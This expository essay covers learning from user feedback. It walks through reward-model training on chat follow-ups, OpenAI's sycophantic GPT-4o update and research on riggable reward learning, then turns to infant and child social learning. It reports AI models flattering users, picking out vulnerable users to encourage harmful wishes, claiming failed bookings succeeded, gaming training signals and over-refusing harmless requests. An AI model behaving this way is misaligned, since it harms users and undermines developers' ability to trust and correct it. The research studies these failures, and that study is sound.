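A hurried user who says "Too long" on Monday may want full detail on Tuesday. Suppose 30% of users have a lasting preference for short emails. They say "Too long" about 60% of long drafts, and other users say it about 20%, when they are busy. After one such remark, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14) ≈ 56% that the preference is lasting. A second remark on another day raises this to 79%. A second remark ten minutes later should hardly raise it, because the same busy morning could explain both. If the user makes only the first remark and then accepts the next three long drafts without complaint, the probability falls to 14%.

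ChatGPT's stored memories already lean towards lasting traits. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed 2,050 of them and found that emotions and perceptions made up about 20% of the mental states they recorded, while desires and intentions were far more prominent. This is only partly reassuring, because a passing wish can be stored as a desire. For example, if a user asks for a short email because they are late for a train, the stored memory might be "prefers short emails", without the reason.

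Designers have tried several safeguards against applying a remark too widely. The filter in *MemBubble* (2026) rejects passing emotions, one-off requests and preferences tied to rewriting a particular text, so it would probably discard "Make it formal". *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a memory that doesn't store moods as facts about the user. Frustration about a deadline makes the deadline more prominent, but the effect fades quickly. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores beliefs that each new interaction can revise, rather than overwriting old entries, which would erase the difference between a preference that changed and one that the user merely withdrew.

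These safeguards make users repeat themselves. For tone and length, I think that is usually acceptable at first, because the user can repeat "Make it formal" in seconds, whereas a wrong profile can affect every email for months without the user knowing why. A sensible default is to apply a remark to the current task, then widen its scope when the user repeats it on different days or with different recipients. There is a stronger case for applying a remark widely from the start when forgetting it would cause harm, as with a request to ask before sending anything to the user's family.

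Developers should also prefer storing feedback in a memory that the user can read and delete over changing the model's weights. They should change shared weights only for feedback that would hold for other people. Only about half of the real complaints and corrections that Don-Yehiya and colleagues screened met that standard. But a mistake can persist even in a memory that the user can read. If an assistant shortens every email after one hurried remark, it never writes the long draft that the user would have accepted, so it never learns that the user is no longer in a hurry. Occasionally offering a longer version would give the user a chance to correct the memory.

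## When approval rewards the wrong behaviour

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an email that appears to come from a client's bank. The assistant refuses, and the user replies, "That's useless." The complaint is sincere, clearly refers to the refusal, and reflects what the user wanted. But if developers train on it, the assistant becomes more willing to help with fraud. Methods for handling wrong labels address a different problem, because this label correctly records what the user thought.

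### Complaints about correct refusals

Peng and colleagues built WildReward, a reward model that learns from users' follow-up messages instead of raters' comparisons. They had an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b, classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat. It marked about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. When the researchers checked 200 of these by hand, the negative and positive labels were mostly right, but some of the negative messages were complaints about refusals that the assistant had been right to make.

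The researchers then labelled a much larger set on a five-level scale, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns of it, which added about 12,310 positive examples. They also had gpt-oss-120b check, for each complaint, whether the assistant had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. This corrected the labels of about 572 complaints about justified refusals. After they discarded the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 examples.

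Four levels of feedback remain, and the reward model estimates the probability that a user's feedback would be better than each of the lowest three. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gets a reward of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The table shows how the two adjustments affected the smaller of two reward models (4 billion parameters). Each score is the percentage of test pairs in which the model rated the right response higher.

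| Training data | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both adjustments | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| No extra positive examples | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| No refusal correction | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Neither | 39.7 | 95.5 |

The 572 corrections are only 0.3% of the data, and they changed the scores on chat, mathematics and code by a point or less. They probably had such a large effect on refusals because few of the other examples involved a refusal at all. (The paper is unclear about whether the model without the correction saw those examples with their original labels or didn't see them.)

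Without the correction, the reward model did well on harmless requests because it preferred almost any answer to a refusal. With the correction, it wrongly preferred a refusal for 28% of harmless requests. The average of the two scores still rose from 63% to 81%, so the correction did more than make the model favour refusals in general. But the extra positive examples, which had nothing to do with refusals, also changed the refusal score by 22 points. Developers who use this kind of data should therefore test the model on both kinds of request after every change to the data.

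The correction also introduces a standard that users didn't supply. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b list sexual content as harmful alongside violence and illegal acts, and many users would disagree. Some other labels may not come from users either. The classifier's instructions allowed it to mark an unclear message as positive if the assistant's answer was good, and as negative if it was poor. The first count found only one positive message for every 17 negative ones, but about a quarter of the labelled examples were positive even before the researchers added more. The classifier's instructions may partly explain the difference.

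WildReward was otherwise fairly successful. Its larger, 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a test of whether reward models can ignore superficial features such as style and length, while the best of eight models trained on comparisons scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0% and the best of those eight scored 95.1%. For the same amount of data, examples from ten times as many users produced better reward models.

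The researchers also used WildReward to train an 8-billion-parameter assistant, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. None of those benchmarks tested refusals, so it is unclear whether the assistant inherited the reward model's weakness on harmless requests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

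OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

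A small change in how reward signals are weighted can be enough to favour flattery over frankness. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.58 to 0.56. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.57. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

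OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It called its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause. It also noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

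OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch the problem. The model did well on fixed sets of test prompts, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals. The company later called this the wrong decision.

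The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on all of these, so the test had some of the same flaw as the training signal.

An investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries for the New York Times, reprinted in the Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds that the winning version was known internally as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. A summary by The Decoder, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. This conflicts with OpenAI's account, in which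 sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder notes that the restored version had problems with sycophancy too.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

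- Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests before release include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing by experts carries more weight.
- Some updates first go to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.

It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people soon regret following bad advice, but it will help less with flattery that they go on enjoying.

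### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy. According to figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

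User reactions still shaped the product. The newsletter article *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes a router that learns from users' behaviour whether to send each request to a quick model or a slower reasoning model. Using such data for routing seems safer than using it to train the models themselves, although a router could still learn to favour whichever model people enjoy more.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with distressed users. This work reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. Experts can object to a reply that a distressed person would welcome. But none of these documents specifies how much weight thumbs ratings now have in training, and neither does OpenAI's 2026 summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra.

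### Learning which users to manipulate

The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that the problem was obvious within days. A model that flattered or misled only a few of its users would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on approval can produce such a model.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with new conversations. They did this in four settings:

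| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking tickets with a tool that always fails | A booking that seems to have worked | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
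| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

In those tests, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from notes about their character, and it encouraged their harmful wishes while treating nearly everyone else properly.

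A rough calculation shows why a small minority of vulnerable users is enough for approval to reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. Encouragement then gets a higher average rating only if the probability that the user is vulnerable is more than 60%. With no other information that probability is 2%, so the model gives good advice. But if the notes contain a trait that is 100 times as common among vulnerable users as among others, the probability rises to about 67%, and encouragement gets the higher average rating.

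The notes in the main experiment described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot. But the model also learned to target vulnerable users when the only difference was that they liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, both groups opened with the same messages and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the rest. Half the users in these versions were vulnerable, so the results don't show that the model would learn to target them from such weak cues if they made up only 2% of users.

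This makes personalization riskier than it looks. A stored memory or persona helps an assistant write formal emails for a user who likes them, but it could also help it identify users who will thank it for bad advice. Feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person judging its answer.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that parts of it are unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. The experiments show that a model can learn bad behaviour without a malicious developer or a majority of users who reward it, but they can't show how often this happens in real products.

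### Safeguards that helped only in part

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. It also improved the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, making them look safer than they were. Even without the added safety training, these tests were poor at detecting the problem. Models trained on manipulable users often scored about the same as before, and when only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, any difference disappeared.

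They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, much as Peng and colleagues had a model check complaints about refusals. They tested filters based on a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried training against the flagged conversations instead of discarding them. The filters often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

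In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter had access to the tool's error messages and was told that hiding them from the user was deceptive, but it still let many of these replies through.

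In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from the borderline replies that remained. A filter is therefore likely to work best on cases like refusals, where the request and the answer contain most of what a judge needs to know. It works less well on replies that are harmful because of what they leave out.

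### When a learner can choose its own goal

These failures have a common structure, which Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse mathematically. They consider an agent that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. A learning process, in their terms, is a rule that takes the full history of an interaction and assigns a probability to each possible reward function. The agent tries to maximize:

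value of a policy = the sum over histories of P(history given the policy) × (the sum over reward functions of P(R given the history) × R(history))

The policy appears only in the first probability, but it affects the result in two ways. It can produce histories that earn more reward, or histories that make an easier reward function more probable.

In one example, a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer decides the career. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because it is easier to succeed as a banker.

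| What the child knows beforehand | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

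A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, so that the agent's experience only provides evidence about those facts. The parents' shared opinion is such a fact when they agree, but if they answer independently they may disagree, and then the child's career depends on which parent the child asked.

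If the child knows that the parents disagree, asking the mother is worth 10 points and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. If asking her takes away 1 point, the child still does it to get the easier goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by either standard, with 10 points instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor.

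Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind if its learning process is unriggable. They also prove that for every riggable process, some reassignment of its reward functions would lead the agent to accept such a loss.

An unriggable learning process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal. Uninfluenceable learning would prevent this. The two conditions are equivalent, on average, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

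In simulations on a small grid, an agent with a riggable learning process also avoided learning. It correctly predicted that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its reward function weighted the two careers equally. It therefore took the banker's money without asking, which scored 4.9 under its own reward function and −0.1 under the doctor's. An assistant with the same flaw would avoid asking whether to send an email when it expected the user to refuse.

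In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, training reinforced whatever replies received approval, including some that received it because they changed what the user believed or did. The models need not have planned to influence users for this to happen.

### Letting a system decide which remarks count

A system that decides which remarks count as feedback can choose the easier goal, as a child can by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose a user says "Too long" about a friendly email. If the system counts the remark, its goal is to write short emails, and it succeeds 60% of the time. If it dismisses the remark as a passing mood, its goal is to write friendly emails, and it succeeds 95% of the time. A system that maximizes its expected success will dismiss the remark, even if it is sure the user meant it.

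An uninfluenceable system would treat the user's wish as a fact and judge both kinds of email by the same probabilities. Suppose the remark is 90% likely to be serious, in which case the user wants short emails. Long friendly emails satisfy a user who wants short ones 10% of the time, and short emails do so 60% of the time. If the user wants friendly emails instead, the figures are 95% for long emails and 50% for short ones. Writing long emails then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.19, and writing short ones with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. The system therefore writes short emails, and it gains nothing by misreading the remark.

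For this to work, the part of the system that interprets remarks must not get credit when the assistant scores well. The assistant must also be unable to affect which remarks reach that part or what people say in them. Cursor's Composer model broke the second condition by issuing invalid commands, which kept its likely failures out of training.

Standard training gives some protection because developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy against it. This protection weakens when they repeat the cycle, because the updated assistant takes part in the conversations that produce the next round of feedback.

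Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable by asking what the agent would have learned if it had followed some default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can write its own note, but that reveals nothing about what people would have written. An email assistant could aim for what the user would have asked for after seeing a plain draft that didn't try to persuade them.

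This requires a good model of what the user would have said, and someone has to choose the default. In the grid simulations, the designers decided which parent counted by making "ask the mother" the default policy, so the correct career was whatever she would say.

The conditions also conflict with Demski's proposal to keep feedback open to reinterpretation. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, since the agent can influence those people. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers have to get much more right in advance, including what counts as asking someone. The researchers leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and easier to modify.

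I think developers of chat assistants should keep the ability to correct their rules for which remarks count, because the first version will surely contain mistakes. They could limit the assistant's influence on these corrections by changing the rules only between training rounds and testing each change on conversations with other models. The people making the changes will probably have used the assistant, so some influence would remain.

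## How infants and children sort what adults show and tell them

Children also have to decide which reactions to learn from, and they start before they can ask what anyone meant. A toddler who sees her father grimace at an olive could conclude that olives taste bad to everyone, that only her father dislikes them, or that he has a toothache and the grimace has nothing to do with olives.

### One reaction, two readings

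Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013), in *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, tested how 18-month-olds interpret an adult's emotional reactions to objects. Each infant sat on their mother's lap, facing an adult across a table with two unfamiliar objects on it. The adult showed pleasure at one object and disgust at the other, and got up to leave. Then someone sat down opposite the infant, held out an open hand and asked for one of the objects without looking at either. The researchers recorded which object the infant touched first.

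They varied two things. The adult either addressed the infant while reacting, with signals such as eye contact and baby talk, or gave no such signals. The person who then asked for an object was either the same adult or a stranger. There were 80 infants in four groups of 20, including a control group that saw no reactions and only received the request. The last column of the table converts the odds into percentages, assuming that half the control group picked the object that the adult liked:

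| Did the adult address the infant? | Who asked for an object? | Odds of choosing the liked object, relative to the control group | Equivalent choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A stranger | 3.9 | 80% |
| No | A stranger | 1.2 | 54% |
| No | The same adult | 5.1 | 83% |

Infants who had only watched the adult seem to have learned what that adult liked. They gave the adult the liked object when the adult came back, but did not favour it when a stranger asked. Infants whom the adult had addressed gave the liked object to the stranger too, as if they had learned that it was the better object. Egyed and colleagues call the first reading person-centred and the second object-centred.

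The groups were small, and the main result barely reached significance (p = 0.047). The researchers also compared each group with the control group, but the important comparison is between the two groups that met a stranger. If the actual counts were close to 16 and 11 infants out of 20, as the last column suggests, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

Gergely, Egyed and Király found signs of the object-centred reading in an earlier experiment, published in 2007, with 64 infants aged 14 months. The infants watched videos in which two adults addressed them and reacted to two objects, each adult liking the one the other disliked. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so if they had credited each adult with a personal taste, they should have looked longer when an adult later chose the object he or she had disliked. They did not look longer when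 both adults had appeared equally often. When one adult had appeared nine times and the other three, the infants expected both to choose the object that had received more pleased reactions. They seem to have pooled the reactions into one judgement of each object, much as a reward model pools the choices of raters who disagree.

### Ostensive cues and natural pedagogy

In psychology, ostensive cues are signals that a person uses to show someone "this is for you". *Meaning as mentalization* lists three that infants may recognize by four or five months: eye contact, infant-directed speech, and turn-taking responses to the infant's behaviour.

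Csibra and Gergely, in *Natural pedagogy*, propose that human communication is specifically adapted to pass on general knowledge. Children can't work out much of what they must learn just by watching, such as why a cook soaks beans overnight. On this theory, infants notice ostensive cues, which signal that someone is communicating with them. They expect these cues to introduce something and expect to learn a fact about it that applies beyond the present occasion. Király (2018), in *Kíváncsiság és társas értelmezési keretek*, describes natural pedagogy as a switch between learning from people about the world and learning about the people themselves.

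Brain responses provide some of the supporting evidence. Parise and Csibra (2013), in *Neural Responses to Multimodal Ostensive Signals in 5-Month-Old Infants*, found overlapping activity for ostensive cues that infants saw and heard. The two kinds together did not produce a larger response, which would make sense if the brain was registering a single fact, that someone was addressing the infant.

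Ostensive cues can also change what kind of thing an infant takes an object to be. In *Seeing behind the surface*, Kovács, Téglás and colleagues showed 48 infants aged 12 months films of a woman sorting cups to one side of a table and plates to the other. A puppet popped up on the correct side each time, so infants learned where to look. The woman then picked up something that looked like a plate and unfolded it into a cup. For one group, she first looked at the camera and greeted the infant in baby talk. For another, she unfolded the object without looking up and spoke in an ordinary adult voice. A third group saw no demonstration.

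When the object reappeared in its plate form, the researchers recorded where infants looked for the puppet:

score = (trials with a first look to the cup side − trials with a first look to the plate side) / (total of both)

Infants the woman had addressed looked to the cup side about 65% of the time (an average score of 0.29). Those who saw the demonstration without being addressed looked to each side equally often, and those who saw no demonstration looked more to the plate side. Watching the object unfold therefore had some effect by itself, but only the addressed infants treated the object as a cup that happened to look like a plate.

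Younger infants show a similar effect with tools. In a study by Futó, Téglás, Csibra and Gergely (2010), a hand brought out an unfamiliar object from each side of a screen and used it, once to produce light and once to produce music. The 10-month-olds expected two objects behind the screen if a voice had greeted them in baby talk, even when the hand had used the same object both times, apparently because they took each function to define a kind of tool. They had no such expectation when a mechanical sound replaced the voice. In a doctoral thesis, Shamsudheen reports that 9-month-olds could keep track of two objects of different familiar kinds when an adult drew attention to them ostensively, but not two objects of the same kind that differed only in features such as colour.

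Being addressed also affects what infants copy. *Social cognition* describes an experiment in which an adult turned on a light by touching a box with their head. Infants quickly learned to do this if the adult had made eye contact first, but hardly any did otherwise. *The development of social learning* likewise reports that infants aged 15 to 18 months are more likely to imitate someone who demonstrates an action to them than someone who addresses no one.

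### What carries over to other people

A word is useful only because other people use it in the same way, but one person's liking for a toy is little evidence of what anyone else likes. Infants appear to recognize this difference. Henderson and Woodward (2012) found that 9-month-olds who had heard one person name an object expected a new person to use the same name. When the first person had only shown a preference for the object, the infants didn't expect the new person to share it. Graham, Stock and Henderson (2006) found that 19-month-olds made a similar distinction between names and desires.

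Buresh and Woodward (2007) repeatedly showed 13-month-olds an adult reaching for one of two toys. The infants looked longer when that adult switched to the other toy, but not when a new adult chose it. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, 13-month-olds expected an actor who liked one object to like another of the same shape in a different colour, but had no expectation about a new actor. The infants generalized the preference across objects but not across people. "Make it formal" raises the same two questions about scope, whether it applies to the user's other emails and whether it applies to other users.

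These results conflict less with the object-centred reading than they seem to. In many of these experiments the actor simply reaches for a toy, and natural pedagogy also predicts that infants will tie such an action to the actor. But the results still show that infants have some grasp of individual preferences well before 18 months. Part of this ability is using an adult's reaction to predict what that adult will do. Phillips, Wellman and Spelke (2002) had an actor look with pleasure at one of two objects, and 12-month-olds expected her to pick that one up, but 8-month-olds did not.

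Young children find it harder to recognize a preference that differs from their own. In a 1997 experiment, Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik gave toddlers crackers and raw broccoli, and most of the children preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both. For some children, she acted delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers, then held out her hand and asked for some food. The 14-month-olds tended to offer whatever they liked themselves, while most 18-month-olds gave her the broccoli.

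Later attempts to repeat this result have been less successful. In *A re-examination of the Broccoli task*, Ruffman and colleagues (2018) did not find convincing evidence that children understand conflicting desires at 18 months. The original result also has a simpler explanation, because a child could hand over the food that went with the smile without thinking about what the experimenter wanted. It is safer to claim that toddlers link preferences to particular people than that they understand why people differ.

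### What the adult was looking at

Infants also have to work out what a remark refers to. In experiments published in 1991 and 1993, the psychologist Dare Baldwin gave each infant a toy and kept another in a bucket. While the infant was looking at the first toy, the experimenter looked into the bucket and said a new word. A learner that linked each word to whatever it was looking at would pick the wrong toy. Infants of 18 and 19 months checked where the speaker was looking, and later picked the toy from the bucket when they heard the word. Infants a couple of months younger mostly avoided the mistake but didn't reliably learn the right link.

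This is a useful comparison for off-target corrections of robots, where a push meant to teach the robot about the laptop can also change what it learns about height. Baldwin's design is also unusually strong because it rules out a simpler explanation. *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* points out that any action directed at an object draws infants' attention to it, so an infant might learn a word after someone points without understanding that the pointing referred to anything. That can't explain the learning when the infant was attending to a different toy as the speaker said the word.

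Infants can use shared history to work out what a speaker means when the speaker's gaze doesn't make it clear. In *Fourteen-Month-Olds Know What "We" Have Shared in a Special Way*, Moll, Richter and colleagues (2008) had an adult make an excited but ambiguous request for one of several objects. The 14-month-olds interpreted the request using what they had previously shared with that particular adult. An email assistant would need the same kind of information to know which draft a user meant by "do it like that one".

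### Whether the adult meant to do it

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) tested whether infants distinguish deliberate actions from accidents. An adult performed two actions on an object, and then something interesting happened. The adult said "There!" after one action to mark it as deliberate and "Woops!" after the other to mark it as an accident. Infants aged 14 to 18 months copied almost twice as many of the deliberate actions as the accidental ones, so they gave accidents less weight but did not ignore them.

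Infants may also consider what else the adult could have done. In a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, an adult again switched on a light with their head. When the adult's hands were free, 69% of 14-month-olds later copied the head movement. When the adult was holding a blanket around their shoulders, only 21% did, and most used their hands instead. The researchers argued that an adult with free hands must have had a reason to use their head. This resembles the reasoning in reward-rational choice.

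Other researchers doubt that infants reason this way. Paulus and colleagues (2011) argued that infants copy a movement when they can match it to one of their own. The adult with free hands rested them on the table, as an infant would when leaning forward to touch the lamp. The blanket removed both that match and the adult's choice to use their hands, so the original experiment can't separate the two explanations.

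### Whom children believe

By preschool age, children keep track of who has been right. In experiments by Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), one speaker named familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly, for example by calling a ball a shoe. The two speakers then gave different names to an unfamiliar object. Children aged three and four tended to accept the accurate speaker's name for it, at least when they could say which speaker had been accurate.

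Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) made the comparison harder by having both speakers make some mistakes. Four-year-olds still preferred the more accurate speaker when one was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds showed a clear preference only when one speaker had never been wrong. They seem to have divided speakers into those who make mistakes and those who don't, while the older children did something closer to estimating how reliable each speaker was.

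Young children can be very trusting, and even a child who can compare two speakers may fail to doubt a single one. Jaswal and colleagues (2010) had an adult repeatedly tell three-year-olds the wrong location of a hidden sticker. Many kept believing the adult, although children became sceptical much sooner when the adult silently marked the wrong location with an arrow.

Asaba and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, found that preschoolers treated praise from a teacher who praised only good work as better evidence of quality than praise from a teacher who praised everything. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose a drawing is equally likely to be good or poor. If a teacher praises 90% of good drawings and 10% of poor ones, praise raises the probability that this drawing is good to 0.9. If the teacher praises 90% of both,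 the probability stays at 0.5.

Developers could apply the same calculation to users. A user who thanks the assistant after every answer gives no information by thanking it, even though each thank-you looks like approval. But the calculation requires an independent way to tell which answers were good, and for many requests developers have only the user's reaction.

### Moral rules, conventions and personal choices

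Adults tell children not to hit, not to eat with their fingers and not to wear sandals in the snow, often in much the same tone. Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana, Larry Nucci and other psychologists have studied whether children treat these as different kinds of rule. They usually describe an act and ask whether it would still be wrong in other circumstances. These are the typical answers:

| Question | Hitting another child | Calling a teacher by their first name | Choosing whom to play with |
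|---|---|---|---|
| Would it be all right if there were no rule against it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be all right at another school that allowed it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be all right if the teacher said so? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Should there be a rule about it at all? | Yes | Perhaps | No, it is up to the child |

Children begin to distinguish moral rules from conventions at about three. Smetana and Braeges (1990) found that children just over two did not make this distinction. By 34 months, children judged that moral offences would be wrong in other places too, and by 42 months they also drew the distinction on other questions, such as whether an act was wrong only because a rule forbade it. Weston and Turiel (1980) asked children aged 5 to 11 about imaginary schools with unusual policies. Most accepted that a school could allow children to take their clothes off, but not that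 it could allow hitting.

Research on personal choices has focused on older children, partly because the questions are harder to ask. Children aged seven and older told Nucci (1981) in interviews that matters such as friendships and hairstyles were a person's own business. Younger children get some practice with personal choices at home. Nucci and Weber (1995) observed three- and four-year-olds with their mothers, who tended to state rules about moral and conventional matters but offered choices and negotiated about personal ones.

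Children can also learn how far a rule extends from the reasons adults give for it, even if "Don't do that" sounds the same each time. When one child hits another, adults and other children usually mention the pain it caused, but when a child breaks a convention, adults are more likely to mention the rule or the resulting disorder.

Three-year-olds also apply the two kinds of rule to different people. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that the children protested against harmful acts by members of their own group and by outsiders alike, but when someone broke the rules of a game, they protested more if the offender belonged to their own group. The children appear to have understood that outsiders might have learned to play differently.

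The boundary between moral rules and conventions varies between cultures. Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) interviewed children and adults in Bhubaneswar, India, and in Chicago. Many of those in India treated rules about food, dress and widowhood as universal and unalterable, although Americans would call them conventions. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the difference may come from beliefs about the world. People who believe that a widow harms her dead husband's spirit by eating fish can condemn the act for the same reason that an American condemns hitting. Even if this is right, someone classifying a rule has to know what the speaker believes the act will do, as well as what the act is.

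### Are ostensive cues special?

The main rival to natural pedagogy is the view that ostensive cues simply make infants pay attention. Senju and Csibra (2008) reported that 6-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first made eye contact or used infant-directed speech. But *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues* (2018), by Gredebäck and colleagues, found that infants follow gaze without such cues. FORRT's *Is ostension any more than attention?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, counts the 2018 study as a successful conceptual replication of a 2014 experiment by Szufnarowska and colleagues, in which attention-grabbing movements with no communicative meaning also led infants to follow gaze. *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention* describes the evidence on eye contact as mixed, although infant-directed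 speech made 6-month-olds more likely to follow an adult's gaze than ordinary speech did.

An important experiment also failed to replicate. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) had found that 9-month-olds remembered what an object looked like if an adult had communicated about it, and where it was if the adult had only reached for it. This strongly supported natural pedagogy theory, because greater attention alone should have improved memory for both. Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues, in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, failed twice to reproduce the result and found moderate statistical support for there being no effect. Silverstein (2020), in *Evaluating the replicability and specificity of evidence for natural pedagogy theory*, argues that simpler mechanisms can easily explain all the evidence for the theory's most specific claim except the 2008 result. The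 same thesis reports that infants can learn to follow gaze through reinforcement, without any built-in expectation about communication.

Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, accepts that infants respond to these cues but doubts that the response evolved for teaching. Newborns who seem to prefer eye contact may just prefer images that look more like a face, since a direct gaze shows larger dark irises. Newly hatched quail are more likely to approach a call they have heard in response to their own cries, but nobody takes this as evidence that they seek teaching. Heyes suggests that infants inherit general tendencies to bond and to learn from others, and that experience turns these into a readiness to be taught.

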